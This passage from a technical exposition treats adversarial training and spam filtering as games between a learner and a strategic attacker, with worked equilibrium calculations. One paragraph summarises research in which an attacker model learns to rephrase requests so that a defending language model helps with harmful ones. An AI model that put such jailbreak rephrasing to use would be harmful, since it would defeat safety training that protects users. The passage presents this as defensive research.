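Ehrenberg and colleagues measured this trade-off in neural networks. The opponents they model can edit inputs without penalty, within the same limit ε as in adversarial training, but gain only from particular errors. A function u(y, y′), with values between 0 and 1, gives an opponent's gain when the model labels an input of class y as y′. The learner specifies a set of plausible functions and trains against the worst of them. This is adversarial training if the set contains every possible function, and ordinary training if it contains only an opponent who gains nothing from any error.

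One set of experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The opponent gained only if the model mistook an animal for a vehicle or a vehicle for an animal. Training against such opponents ("strategic training") gave these accuracies for a ResNet18, a moderately sized image network:

| Training | Unaltered images | Opponent who wants animal–vehicle errors | Opponent who wants any error |
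|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Strategic | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

Strategic training gained 6.0 percentage points when its assumption about the opponent was correct and lost 12.1 when the opponent wanted any error. In the insurance calculation, the break-even probability of the unrestricted opponent is therefore 6.0/18.1, again about one third.

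The gain was smaller, at 2.9 points, against opponents who wanted errors within a category, such as a dog mistaken for a cat. This strategic training also lost 4.8 points against the unrestricted opponent and did slightly worse on unaltered images (78.9% compared with 79.8%). Ehrenberg and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial attacks tend to stay within a category anyway, because those errors are the easiest to cause. An opponent who wants the easiest errors therefore behaves much like a hostile one, and worst-case training defends against few attacks he wouldn't make, so knowing the motive helps most when the opponent wants errors that are harder to cause.

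### Separate losses for the attack and the defence

Robey and colleagues also argue that adversarial training should be a non-zero-sum game, although their attacker still wants as many errors as possible. Their reason is the loss function used in training. The classification error is 0 or 1 for each input, so it has no useful gradient, and training programs replace it with a smooth upper bound. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The learner can limit the error by minimizing this bound, but maximizing it doesn't necessarily raise the error, so it doesn't work for the attacker.

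A version of their example with ten classes shows how the attack fails. Suppose one permitted edit gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The model is still right, and the cross-entropy is about 2.2. Another permitted edit gives the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. The model is now wrong, but the cross-entropy is only about 0.7. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first edit and misses the error that the second would cause.

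Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class, the attacker looks for the edit that most increases that class's score relative to the correct class's score, then uses whichever edit gives the largest difference. If that difference is positive, the model has made an error. The learner still minimises cross-entropy on the edited inputs.

On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and ε = 8/255, the method's final model kept 45.4% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, compared with 39.9% for standard adversarial training. On unaltered images, the method reached 85.3% and standard training 83.2%. Most of the advantage under attack came from avoiding a decline late in training. When each method used its best checkpoint instead of its last, standard training was slightly ahead under the same attack, at 46.7% against 45.7%. These accuracies under attack were modest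 even in 2023, as the strongest model in the paper's comparison of attacks kept about 71% at the same ε.

The formulation has since had a mixed reception. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument at chapter length. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) also gives the attack its own objective, and found that such bilevel methods generally beat standard adversarial training. But *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (November 2026) still uses cross-entropy for both the learner and the attack.

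*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models, where the poor attacks have a different cause. An attacker model learns to rephrase requests, and a defender model learns to help with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither helps nor deflects. Instead, the attacker earns reward when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, provided the rephrased request keeps its original meaning. Training Qwen2.5-7B this way made attacks less successful while preserving or improving the model's usefulness.

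In both cases, researchers choose the attacker's objective to produce good training examples, not to estimate what a real opponent wants. A spam-filter provider that adopted Robey and colleagues' method would have a stronger simulated attacker, but would still be preparing for a sender who wants the filter to make every possible error.

### Best responses that never settle

Even in a zero-sum game, adversarial training may not find the equilibrium. The filter example shows this if disguising spam takes the hostile sender 3 units of effort. Against the lenient filter, the disguise is worth the effort because it raises the learner's loss by 7. The learner responds with the strict filter, against which the disguise adds only 1 to the loss. The sender therefore returns to plain spam, the learner returns to the lenient filter, and the cycle starts again. Subtracting the sender's effort from the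 learner's loss, as before, makes the game zero-sum without changing the best responses, so the cycle remains.

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that something similar happens to a linear classifier trained on its opponent's latest attack. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, and feature j has mean yμⱼ. The opponent can shift each feature by up to ε. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if |μⱼ| is at most ε, because the opponent can then erase or reverse the feature's relation to the label.

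Suppose μⱼ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, and consider inputs with label +1. If the model gives the feature a positive weight, the opponent shifts the feature down to a mean of −0.01. The model retrains on the shifted data and gives the feature a negative weight. The opponent then shifts the feature up to a mean of 0.03, and the weight turns positive again after retraining. With enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the model keeps relying on these features and never converges.

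The game has an equilibrium, and the model is the same in every equilibrium. In the one that Balcan and colleagues construct, the opponent shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its mean, which makes the feature uninformative, and the model gives it zero weight. The opponent then has no reason to change the shift, since changing an ignored feature doesn't affect the loss. This shift is smaller than the largest one the opponent could make. Always using the largest shift would reverse the feature and make it informative again.

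The learner can avoid the cycle by anticipating the response to its weights instead of reacting to the previous attack. For a linear model, the worst shift is −yε times the sign of each weight. With the hinge loss, which is zero once an example is on the correct side by a sufficient margin, the problem becomes

min_w E[max(0, 1 − y xᵀw + ε‖w‖₁)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and E is the average over the data. Balcan and colleagues compared this method with alternating best responses on artificial data with one robust feature, which matched the label 70% of the time, and 2,000 non-robust ones with μⱼ = 0.01. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. Anticipating the attack gave 70% on both. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, the accuracies under attack after ten rounds were about 20% and 80%.

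These experiments used linear models, so they do not show that adversarial training of neural networks cycles in the same way. Real training also takes small steps instead of finding a full best response each time. On the handwritten digits, alternating training did about as well as the other method with one gradient step per round. Its accuracy under attack fell by about 10 points with a second step and by almost 20 with a third.

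*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that alternating best responses converge if the cost is strictly convex in one player's choice and strictly concave in the other's, and if each player solves its problem exactly. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) proves that, with a suitable penalty on the players' changes, convergence holds for a game of this general shape between a generator of harmful inputs and a classifier that tries to detect them. Balcan and colleagues' game is not convex-concave.

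Outside such conditions, failures still appear. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) studies an eavesdropper and a detector on a quantum communication channel, training each fully against a frozen copy of the other. As a control, the paper retrains one side several times against the same opponent to measure how much the results vary by chance. If that variation is as large as the swings between rounds, the swings are not evidence that the two sides are responding to each other's changes.

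### Attacks sampled at random

Averaging over an opponent's edits, instead of assuming the worst one, does not by itself account for the opponent's motives. *How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (Ding, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an opponent who draws an edit δ at random from the permitted range, with probability density proportional to exp(γℓ(w, x + δ, y)). More damaging edits are more likely, and γ sets how much more. The learner minimises its average loss over these draws. As γ approaches zero, the edits become uniform noise. As γ grows without limit, the opponent almost always chooses the worst edit, and the problem becomes minimax.

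Ding and colleagues call this opponent Bayesian because the formula resembles Bayes' rule, with a uniform prior over edits and a "likelihood" that favours large losses. This prior is part of the attack, and the learner has no prior over the opponent's objective.

Preparing for a weak attack left their model vulnerable to PGD, a stronger one. On CIFAR-10, the model classified 65.4% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 55.6% for a standard adversarially trained model, but under PGD its accuracy was only 11.2%, compared with 43.7% for the standard model. It did better than the standard model on sampled attacks (62.5% vs. 55.8%), but that test used γ = 0.001, which makes the attack close to random noise.

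*Adversarial Machine Learning* describes an approach in which the randomness comes from the defender's uncertainty about the attacker. The defender draws possible aims and beliefs for the attacker from a probability distribution, works out the best attack for each draw, and uses the frequencies of these attacks as a forecast. In the filter game, the defender forecasts disguised spam with probability p, because hostile senders, unlike profit-seekers, disguise their messages. Ding and colleagues' opponent always favours whatever hurts the learner, and no positive value of γ makes him prefer to leave his spam undisguised.

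## The Bayesian regression game and a worked example

In a Bayesian regression game, each player's cost depends on both the weights w and the transformed training sample X̄. Guo and colleagues define the costs as

θ_l(w, X̄) = Σᵢ c_{l,i} f_l(w, x̄ᵢ, yᵢ) + Ω_l(w) for the learner, and

θ_d(w, X̄, c_d) = Σᵢ c_{d,i} f_d(w, x̄ᵢ, zᵢ) + Ω_d(X, X̄) for the data generator.

The sums run over the n training examples. Row i of X̄ is x̄ᵢ, which in the spam case is message i as the sender would rewrite it. The loss f_l measures how far the model's prediction for the rewritten message is from the true label yᵢ, and f_d measures how far it is from zᵢ, the prediction that the data generator wants. Ω_l penalizes large weights, and Ω_d penalizes the data generator for changing X into X̄. Since Ω_l depends only on w and Ω_d only on X̄, the players affect each other only through the predictions.

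The learner has a cost weight c_l for each training example, just as the data generator has a weight c_d. A provider might give a customer's invoice a much larger weight than an advertisement. Brückner and colleagues point out that the cost of letting spam through depends on the size of the message, so a long spam message might get a larger weight than a short one. The data generator's weights vary because this one player represents many senders with different stakes. A phishing message might have a weight of 5 and a club newsletter a weight of 0.1.

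In Brückner and colleagues' version, each player's weights sum to one, and a separate coefficient scales the penalty for manipulation. Guo and colleagues drop both conventions, so the overall size of c_d matters as well as the relative sizes of its entries. Multiplying a player's whole cost function by a positive constant does not change any best response, so doubling every entry of c_d has the same effect as halving the manipulation penalty. A learner that is unsure how hard it is for a sender to rewrite his messages can therefore represent that uncertainty in its prior over c_d.

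In the quadratic version of the game, f_l = (xᵀw − y)² and f_d = (xᵀw − z)². The learner's penalty is λ‖w‖², as in ridge regression, and the penalty for manipulation is the sum of the squared changes to all the entries of X. Guo and colleagues also give a logistic version, with losses log(1 + exp(−y xᵀw)) and log(1 + exp(−z xᵀw)), which they consider better suited to yes-or-no problems such as spam filtering. The quadratic version, however, has explicit formulas for the best responses.

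The targets z may equal the labels y, in which case the data generator accepts a penalty for editing the examples to make them easier to predict. Someone who sends legitimate mail is in roughly this position, since both he and the provider want the filter to let it through. Brückner and Scheffer computed the edits of a model sender who cared equally about every message, and the results matched this expectation. With the smallest editing penalty they tried, he made about 32 word changes per spam message but only 3 per legitimate one. With a penalty 16 times as large, he still made about 16 changes to each spam message and almost none to legitimate mail.

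### Who knows what

Both players know X, y, z, the learner's cost weights c_l and the form of both cost functions, but only the data generator knows the drawn value of c_d. The data generator's strategy σ specifies a transformed sample σ(c_d) for every possible value of c_d, not just the one drawn, because the learner's best regression weights depend on what the data generator would do for each value.

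*Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) defines a general Bayesian game in which every player has a private type. The learner in a Bayesian regression game has no type, so its strategy is a single vector w.

Guo and colleagues follow Großhans and colleagues in arguing that only the learner should be uncertain. The aim is to find a model that holds up against new kinds of attack, and an ordinary model is fragile because its owner does not know what attackers want. Uncertainty about the provider's costs would make the sender average over several possible filters. The provider's aims are also easier to guess, since nearly every provider wants to block spam and deliver everything else.

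The learner knows the targets z, so its prior covers only how much the data generator cares about each prediction. Giving some probability to c_{d,i} = 0 allows for a sender who doesn't care about message i. Representing uncertainty about whether a sender wants a score of −1 or +1 for that message would require a prior over z as well.

### The two equilibrium conditions

A pair (w*, σ*) is a Bayesian equilibrium if

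E_q[θ_l(w*, σ*(c_d))] ≤ E_q[θ_l(w, σ*(c_d))] for every w, and

θ_d(w*, σ*(c_d), c_d) ≤ θ_d(w*, X̄, c_d) for every X̄ and almost every c_d.

Here E_q is the average over types drawn from q. "Almost every" means that types with a total probability of zero can be ignored, since they do not affect the learner's average.

The learner's condition has the same σ* on both sides because the learner holds the data generator's edits fixed when it compares w* with another w. In a simultaneous game, the generator cannot see w and react to it. If the edits changed with w, the learner would be solving for the commitment solution instead, and would generally get different weights.

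Suppose the prior puts all its probability on one value c of the cost weights. The average then has only one term, and σ* matters only at c, where it gives a single sample X̄* = σ*(c). The conditions become

θ_l(w*, X̄*) ≤ θ_l(w, X̄*) for every w, and θ_d(w*, X̄*, c) ≤ θ_d(w*, X̄, c) for every X̄.

These inequalities define a Nash equilibrium of the game that Brückner and colleagues study, in which the players know each other's costs. Whether an equilibrium exists and whether it is unique depend on further conditions on the costs.

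### How the data generator changes each input

In the quadratic game, the data generator's best response to given weights w has an exact formula, which Guo and colleagues credit to Großhans and colleagues. His cost is a sum over examples, so he can treat each one separately. Leaving out the index i and writing c for c_{d,i}, he chooses x̄ to minimise

c(x̄ᵀw − z)² + ‖x̄ − x‖².

At the minimum the gradient is zero, so c(x̄ᵀw − z)w + (x̄ − x) = 0, or

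x̄ = x − c(x̄ᵀw − z)w.

The unknown x̄ still appears on the right, but only through its score x̄ᵀw. Multiplying both sides by w and subtracting z gives

x̄ᵀw − z = (xᵀw − z) − c‖w‖²(x̄ᵀw − z), and therefore x̄ᵀw − z = (xᵀw − z)/(1 + c‖w‖²).

Substituting this into the equation for x̄ gives the best response,

x̄ = x − [c(xᵀw − z)/(1 + c‖w‖²)] w.

The cost is strictly convex in x̄, so this is the only minimum.

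The input moves along w because any movement at right angles to w would increase the penalty for manipulation without changing the score. The factor xᵀw − z is the gap between the original score and the target. Its sign sets the direction of the move, and if the gap is zero, the data generator leaves the example alone. The factor c in the numerator is the weight he places on the prediction, and he moves the input further when c is larger. When c is zero he does nothing, and as c grows without limit the score approaches the target.

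The denominator, 1 + c‖w‖², is the factor by which the gap shrinks. Moving the input by one multiple of w changes the score by ‖w‖², so when the weights are large, a short move achieves a lot. The data generator closes a fraction c‖w‖²/(1 + c‖w‖²) of the gap, which increases with the size of the weights. The new score is a weighted average of the old score and the target,

x̄ᵀw = (xᵀw + c‖w‖²z)/(1 + c‖w‖²).

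*Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) derives this average for the case where c is the same for every example. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the starting point for a faster algorithm. The learner moves first in both papers, but the formula is the same because it is the best response to a given w in either game.

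The filter from the beginning gave "prize" a weight of 0.5 and "meeting" a weight of −0.3, so ‖w‖² = 0.34. A message containing "prize" twice scores 1.0. Suppose the sender wants a score of −1 and has c = 5. The gap is 2 and the denominator is 2.7, so he subtracts 10/2.7 ≈ 3.70 times w from the message. The count of "prize" falls from 2 to 0.15, the count of "meeting" rises from 0 to 1.11, and the score falls to −0.26. The penalty for this manipulation is 4.7. Adding "meeting" four times, as the sender did in the earlier example, lowers the score only to −0.2 and carries a penalty of 16.

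The model lets the data generator choose fractional word counts, such as 0.15, which no real message can have. Brückner and colleagues accept this simplification because the theory needs a continuous range of actions. They expect these extra options will typically make the learner more defensive than it needs to be, but less defensive than under worst-case play.

The squared loss is a less natural choice for a spammer. If a message already scores −3 and his target is −1, he incurs a manipulation penalty to raise the score, which makes the message look more suspicious. Brückner and Scheffer avoid this with losses that only reward lower scores. They prove that the input still moves along w for any convex, differentiable loss, provided that the manipulation penalty is the squared distance. The loss affects only the length of the move. If f_d is the score itself, the sender subtracts (c/2)w from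 every message, however low its score already is. If f_d is log(1 + exp(xᵀw)), he makes smaller changes to messages with lower scores, and almost none to those very likely to get through.

With squared loss, the learner's best response to a strategy σ is also explicit. It is a form of ridge regression,

w = (E_q[X̄ᵀCX̄] + λI)⁻¹ E_q[X̄]ᵀCy,

where X̄ = σ(c_d) and C is the diagonal matrix with the entries of c_l on its diagonal. The learner needs the average of the transformed samples and also the average of their squares and products, so it cannot simply fit the model to an average transformed sample. At an equilibrium, w and σ satisfy both best-response formulas at once.

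### One message and a known sender

The smallest possible case has one spam message with one feature, so that w and x are single numbers. Let x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0. The learner wants a prediction of 1, and the sender wants a prediction of 0. With c_l = 1 and λ = 0.1, the costs are

(x̄w − 1)² + 0.1w² for the learner, and c(x̄w)² + (x̄ − 1)² for the sender.

The formula for the sender's best response gives x̄ = 1 − cw²/(1 + cw²) = 1/(1 + cw²). The sender shrinks the input towards zero, and shrinks it more if he cares more or the weight is larger.

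The learner's expected cost is w²(E[x̄²] + 0.1) − 2wE[x̄] + 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = E[x̄]/(E[x̄²] + 0.1).

At this weight, the expected cost simplifies to 1 − wE[x̄], or one minus the average prediction. This formula can be used to check the figures that follow.

If the sender does not care about the prediction (c = 0), he leaves the input at 1. The learner chooses w = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909, and its cost is 0.091. The penalty on the weight keeps the prediction slightly below 1.

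Now suppose that c = 1 and the learner knows it. At an equilibrium, x̄ = 1/(1 + w²) and w = x̄/(x̄² + 0.1). Eliminating x̄ gives

w + 0.1w(1 + w²)² = 1 + w².

The only solution is w ≈ 1.574, which makes both sides about 3.48. The input is then x̄ ≈ 1/3.48 ≈ 0.288 and the prediction is 1.574 × 0.288 ≈ 0.453. The learner's cost is (0.453 − 1)² + 0.1 × 1.574² ≈ 0.300 + 0.248 ≈ 0.547.

The presence of an attacker has raised the weight from 0.909 to 1.574, even though smaller weights give an attacker less influence over the score. The reason becomes clear if the players respond to each other in turn, starting from the weight that suits an unaltered message:

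| Response | w | x̄ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner fits the original message | 0.909 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Sender shrinks the input | 0.909 | 0.548 | 0.498 |
| Learner raises the weight | 1.370 | 0.548 | 0.750 |
| Sender shrinks the input further | 1.370 | 0.348 | 0.476 |
| Learner raises the weight again | 1.574 | 0.348 | 0.547 |
| Sender shrinks the input again | 1.574 | 0.288 | 0.453 |

The learner compensates for a smaller input with a larger weight. But a larger weight makes each unit of input affect the prediction more, so the sender has more to gain from shrinking it. The sequence settles here, unlike the one Balcan and colleagues describe, because at 0.288 the learner's best weight is still 1.574. The players only reason through these steps, since they each move once and at the same time.

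Once the sender has responded to w, the prediction is w/(1 + w²). This peaks at 0.5 when w = 1, so raising the weight beyond 1 lowers the prediction that the learner is trying to raise. The learner still raises its weight because it takes x̄ as given. If it expects an input of 0.548, increasing its weight from 0.909 to 1.370 reduces its cost from 0.335 to 0.250. A sender who anticipates this increase will move the input below 0.548.

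The escalation leaves both players worse off. At w = 0.909 and x̄ = 0.548, the learner's cost is 0.335 and the sender's is 0.452, compared with 0.547 and 0.712 at the equilibrium. A learner that could commit to its weight before the sender acted would choose a smaller one.

A more determined sender does not always drive the weight higher. The equilibria for several known values of c are:

| c | w | x̄ | Prediction | Learner's cost |
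|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 1.574 | 0.288 | 0.453 | 0.547 |
| 2 | 1.423 | 0.198 | 0.282 | 0.718 |
| 10 | 0.932 | 0.103 | 0.096 | 0.904 |

The learner's best weight, x̄/(x̄² + 0.1), is largest when x̄ = √0.1 ≈ 0.316. Below that, a larger weight adds too little to the prediction to justify the penalty, so the learner lowers the weight as x̄ shrinks. At c = 10 the weight is almost back to where it was with no attacker, but the prediction is close to the sender's target. The size of a weight is therefore a poor measure of how much pressure a feature is under.

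In the same example, a helpful sender with c = 1 and z = 1 has the best response x̄ = (1 + w)/(1 + w²). At the equilibrium, the sender raises the input to 1.069 and the learner lowers its weight to 0.860. The learner's cost is 0.080, slightly below the 0.091 it would have if the sender left the input unchanged.

### Two possible senders

Return to a sender who wants a prediction of 0, but suppose the learner does not know how much he cares. Its prior gives equal probability to c = 0 and c = 2, so the mean of c is still 1. The inactive type (c = 0) leaves the input at 1. The active type (c = 2) sends a = 1/(1 + 2w²). The learner's averages are E[x̄] = (1 + a)/2 and E[x̄²] = (1 + a²)/2, so its best response is

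w = (1 + a)/(1.2 + a²).

The solution is w ≈ 1.015 and a ≈ 0.327. As a check, substituting w gives 2w² ≈ 2.062, so a ≈ 1/3.062 ≈ 0.327. The average input is then about 0.663 and the average squared input about 0.553, which gives w ≈ 0.663/0.653 ≈ 1.015.

The prediction is 1.015 for the inactive type and 0.332 for the active one. The squared errors are close to 0 and about 0.447, which average 0.223. Adding the penalty of 0.103 gives an expected cost of about 0.327. (That this matches the active type's input to three decimals is a coincidence.)

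A learner might be tempted to simplify the problem by replacing its prior with the mean, c = 1, and playing the Nash equilibrium weight of 1.574. Suppose that the sender knows it does this, so each type responds to 1.574. The calculation is then:

| Type | x̄ | Prediction | Squared error | Penalty | Learner's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive (c = 0) | 1 | 1.574 | 0.330 | 0.248 | 0.577 |
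| Active (c = 2) | 0.168 | 0.264 | 0.541 | 0.248 | 0.789 |
| Average | 0.584 | 0.919 | 0.435 | 0.248 | 0.683 |

The expected cost of 0.683 is more than twice the 0.327 at the Bayesian equilibrium. The larger weight does not protect the learner against the active type either, because the learner's cost at the Bayesian equilibrium is only 0.103 against the inactive type and 0.550 against the active one.

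The average prediction of 0.919 looks good only because it averages one prediction that is far too high and one that is far too low. A weight of 1.574 is the right response to an input of 0.288, but neither type sends an input close to that. The active type cares twice as much as a sender with c = 1, but it cannot reduce the input by twice as much, because a sender with c = 1 already removes most of it. The average input is therefore 0.584, about double the 0.288 that a learner using the mean of c would expect.

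The figure of 0.683 assumes that the sender knows about the learner's shortcut. If he believes the learner is playing the Bayesian equilibrium, the active type sends 0.327 instead of 0.168, and the weight of 1.574 gives an expected cost of 0.531, which is less than 0.683 but still well above 0.327.

Knowing the sender's type can make the learner worse off. Suppose the learner observed c before choosing w, and the sender knew this. They would then play the Nash equilibrium for c = 0 or for c = 2, with costs to the learner of 0.091 and 0.718, an average of 0.405. Without the information, the learner's expected cost is 0.327. When the learner is unsure of the type, it keeps its weight down to 1.015 because the sender may be inactive, so the active type shrinks the input only to 0.327. When the active type knows it has been identified, it expects a weight of 1.423 and shrinks the input to 0.198.

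If the learner secretly found out the sender's type, its average cost would fall to 0.287. The sender would still expect a weight of 1.015, but the learner would use 0.909 against the inactive type and 1.580 against the active one.

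## When an equilibrium exists, when it is unique and how to compute it

The one-message games so far have each had a single equilibrium, but a small change to the numbers gives three. Suppose that the message's feature is originally 0 and that the learner and the sender both want a prediction of 1, with c = 1 and λ = 0.1 as before. The costs are

(x̄w − 1)² + 0.1w² for the learner, and (x̄w − 1)² + x̄² for the sender.

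The learner and the sender want the same thing but have to choose matching signs for w and x̄. In one equilibrium w ≈ 1.470 and x̄ ≈ 0.465, and in another both signs are reversed. In both, the prediction is 0.684 and each player's cost is 0.316. In the third equilibrium, w = x̄ = 0 and each player's cost is 1. If the learner aims at the positive equilibrium and the sender at the negative one, the prediction is −0.684 and each player's cost is 3.05, about three times the cost at w = x̄ = 0.

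Brückner and colleagues warn that such mismatches can be arbitrarily bad for both sides. They argue that playing an equilibrium strategy is rational only if the game has exactly one equilibrium.

### Known costs

Existence is the easier question when the players know each other's costs. Brückner and colleagues prove that at least one Nash equilibrium exists if three conditions hold. First, the losses are convex and twice continuously differentiable in the score. Second, the penalties Ω_l and Ω_d are strongly convex, meaning that their curvature never falls below some positive amount. Third, each player's set of actions is compact (closed and bounded) and convex (any weighted average of two permitted actions is also permitted).

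Under these conditions, each player has exactly one best response to any action of the other, and it changes continuously with that action. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself maps at least one point to itself. Applied to the best responses, the theorem gives a pair of actions that are best responses to each other. The game between a hostile sender with two templates and a provider with two filters has no such pair. Its action sets are not convex, because no filter lies between the strict one and the lenient one.

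The convexity condition also rules out the most natural loss for a filter, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Brückner and colleagues use the logistic loss or a smoothed hinge loss instead.

Their Theorem 8 guarantees a unique equilibrium under three further conditions. The first is that the two players' losses have the same second derivative at every score. Squared losses meet it whatever the targets y and z are, and so do logistic losses. Another condition is that the penalty for changing one message does not depend on the changes to other messages, unless both players give every message the same weight. The squared distance meets this one. The remaining condition requires enough regularisation from the two players together:

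κ_l κ_d > s² c_lᵀc_d.

Here κ_l and κ_d are the smallest curvatures of the two penalties, and s is the largest possible value of ½|f_l′ + f_d′|, where f_l′ and f_d′ are the slopes of the two losses with respect to the score.

In the one-message game κ_l = 2λ and κ_d = 2. If the learner wants a prediction of 1 and the sender wants 0, the slopes at a prediction p are 2(p − 1) and 2p, and half their sum is 2p − 1. With w and x̄ both between 0 and 1, its absolute value is at most 1, so the condition becomes 4λ > 1, or λ > 0.25. The game can need more regularisation when the players agree. If both want 1, each slope is 2(p − 1), so the slopes add instead of partly cancelling, and at p = 0 the condition already requires λ > 1. This is close to the true threshold for this game, because the two equilibria away from zero satisfy (1 + w²)² = 1/λ and so exist only if λ is below 1.

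For logistic losses, Brückner and colleagues simplify the condition. Suppose the learner's penalty is ½ρ_l‖w‖², the data generator's is ρ_d times the average of ½‖x̄ᵢ − xᵢ‖², and every message has weight 1/n. Then the equilibrium is unique if ρ_l ρ_d is at least 1. If the penalty on senders for rewriting messages halves, the learner has to double ρ_l to keep the guarantee. This fits the usual advice to regularise more strongly when the training data represent future data poorly.

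### The flaw in the 2009 proof

Brückner and Scheffer had claimed in 2009 that much less was needed. Their Theorem 1 required convex, twice differentiable losses, strictly convex penalties, and compact convex action sets. It also required that, for each label, one player's loss rise with the score while the other's fall. It set no minimum for the penalties and did not require equal curvatures.

The proof concerned the matrix of derivatives of both players' slopes. If this matrix is positive definite everywhere, meaning that vᵀJv is positive for every nonzero vector v, the equilibrium is unique. Brückner and Scheffer split the matrix into parts and argued from the signs of the parts' eigenvalues. Kanzow found the mistake in 2010, by Brückner and colleagues' account. In a game the matrix is generally not symmetric, and positive eigenvalues do not make an asymmetric matrix positive definite.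 Nor do they carry over to sums. For example, the matrices

[[1, 4], [0, 1]] and [[1, 0], [4, 1]]

both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum, [[2, 4], [4, 2]], has eigenvalues 6 and −2.

The 2009 theorem's proof is flawed, and its conclusion that the equilibrium is unique is also false. Consider one message with x = 1. The sender's loss is the score, so his cost is x̄w + ½(x̄ − 1)² and his best response is x̄ = 1 − w. The learner's penalty is ½w², and its loss falls as the score rises, with a slope of −9 for scores below 0.12 and −1 for scores above 0.18, changing smoothly in between. All the conditions of the theorem hold. The learner's best response is to set w equal to x̄ times the steepness of its loss. This game has equilibria at w = 0.9, x̄ = 0.1 and at w = x̄ = 0.5. At the first, the score is 0.09 and the steepness is 9, so the learner's best response is 9 × 0.1 = 0.9. At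 the second, the score is 0.25 and the steepness is 1, so it is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

In this example the learner's loss is curved and the sender's is linear, which violates the equal-curvature condition of Theorem 8. Brückner and colleagues call that condition a crucial restriction, and it does exclude some plausible opponents. For example, a sender who earns a fixed amount for each unit by which he lowers the score has a linear loss, while most learners use a curved one.

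### Unknown costs

Harsanyi's existence theorem covers only games with finitely many players, actions, payoff parameters and types, as Hellman and Levy point out, so it does not settle whether an equilibrium exists when the costs are private. They cite a three-player game by Simon, with a continuum of states, to which the theorem does not extend. Without a common prior, a game may have no Bayesian equilibrium even if it has finitely many actions. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) describes such a game, in which the types include every possible hierarchy of beliefs, and proves that an equilibrium exists under an extra condition on beliefs called absolute continuity.

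Bayesian regression games have continuous actions and often continuous priors, so they need their own theorems. In a 2013 paper, Großhans and colleagues proved the first ones for quadratic costs. According to Guo and colleagues, Theorems 1 and 2 of that paper assume that every cost weight has a finite mean under the prior, and Theorem 2 gives sufficient conditions for a unique equilibrium.

The best-response formula shows why a finite mean is a natural assumption. The data generator moves an input by a distance of

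c|xᵀw − z|‖w‖/(1 + c‖w‖²).

Since 1 + c‖w‖² is at least 2√c‖w‖, the squared distance is at most c(xᵀw − z)²/4. The learner's version of ridge regression uses the average squares and products of the transformed inputs, which are finite if c has a finite mean.

A finite mean is enough for an equilibrium to exist in the quadratic game. The proof uses the map from any weights w to the learner's best response when every type of data generator best-responds to w. This map is continuous. The learner can always choose w = 0, which makes its objective Σᵢ c_{l,i}yᵢ², so its best response never has λ‖w‖² above that amount. The map therefore sends a ball of weights into itself, and by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point, which is an equilibrium. Even if the prior has infinitely many types, the fixed point is a vector with one entry per feature, because only the data generator has a private type and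 its best response is unique. The argument does not determine how many equilibria there are.

### Equilibrium as a variational inequality

Guo and colleagues extended the theory beyond quadratic costs by rewriting the equilibrium conditions in terms of slopes. At the minimum of a smooth convex function over a convex set, no permitted move goes downhill. Combining this requirement for both players gives a single inequality. The pair (w*, σ*) is a Bayesian equilibrium exactly if

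E_q[⟨w − w*, ∇_w θ_l(w*, σ*(c_d))⟩ + ⟨σ(c_d) − σ*(c_d), ∇_X̄ θ_d(w*, σ*(c_d), c_d)⟩] ≥ 0

for every permitted w and σ. The symbol ∇ stands for the slopes of a cost with respect to each entry of w or X̄, and the angle brackets multiply matching entries and add the results. Setting σ = σ* leaves the condition that the learner cannot improve. Setting w = w* and changing σ for only some types leaves the same condition for those types.

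This problem is a variational inequality. Guo and colleagues adapted the approach from a 2016 paper by Ui, which gave a general condition for a unique Bayesian equilibrium but did not consider how to compute it. If the prior is continuous, the problem is infinite-dimensional because the unknown includes the whole function σ. The dimension depends on what the players can condition their actions on. In *Engineering Social Optimality via Utility Shaping in Non-Cooperative Games under Incomplete Information* (2025), actions depend only on a public signal, so the unknown is an ordinary vector for each value of the signal.

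The equivalence holds if each player's cost is convex and continuously differentiable in their own action, the action sets are closed and convex, and the slopes satisfy a condition on their average size. This last condition requires the square of the data generator's slopes to have a finite average. In the quadratic game this square contains c_d², so the condition is stronger there than the finite means that Großhans and colleagues assumed, although Guo and colleagues describe it as slightly weaker.

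### Monotonicity

Let T(w, σ) be the combined list of both players' slopes. T is monotone if, for any two strategy pairs β and β′,

⟨T(β) − T(β′), β − β′⟩ ≥ 0,

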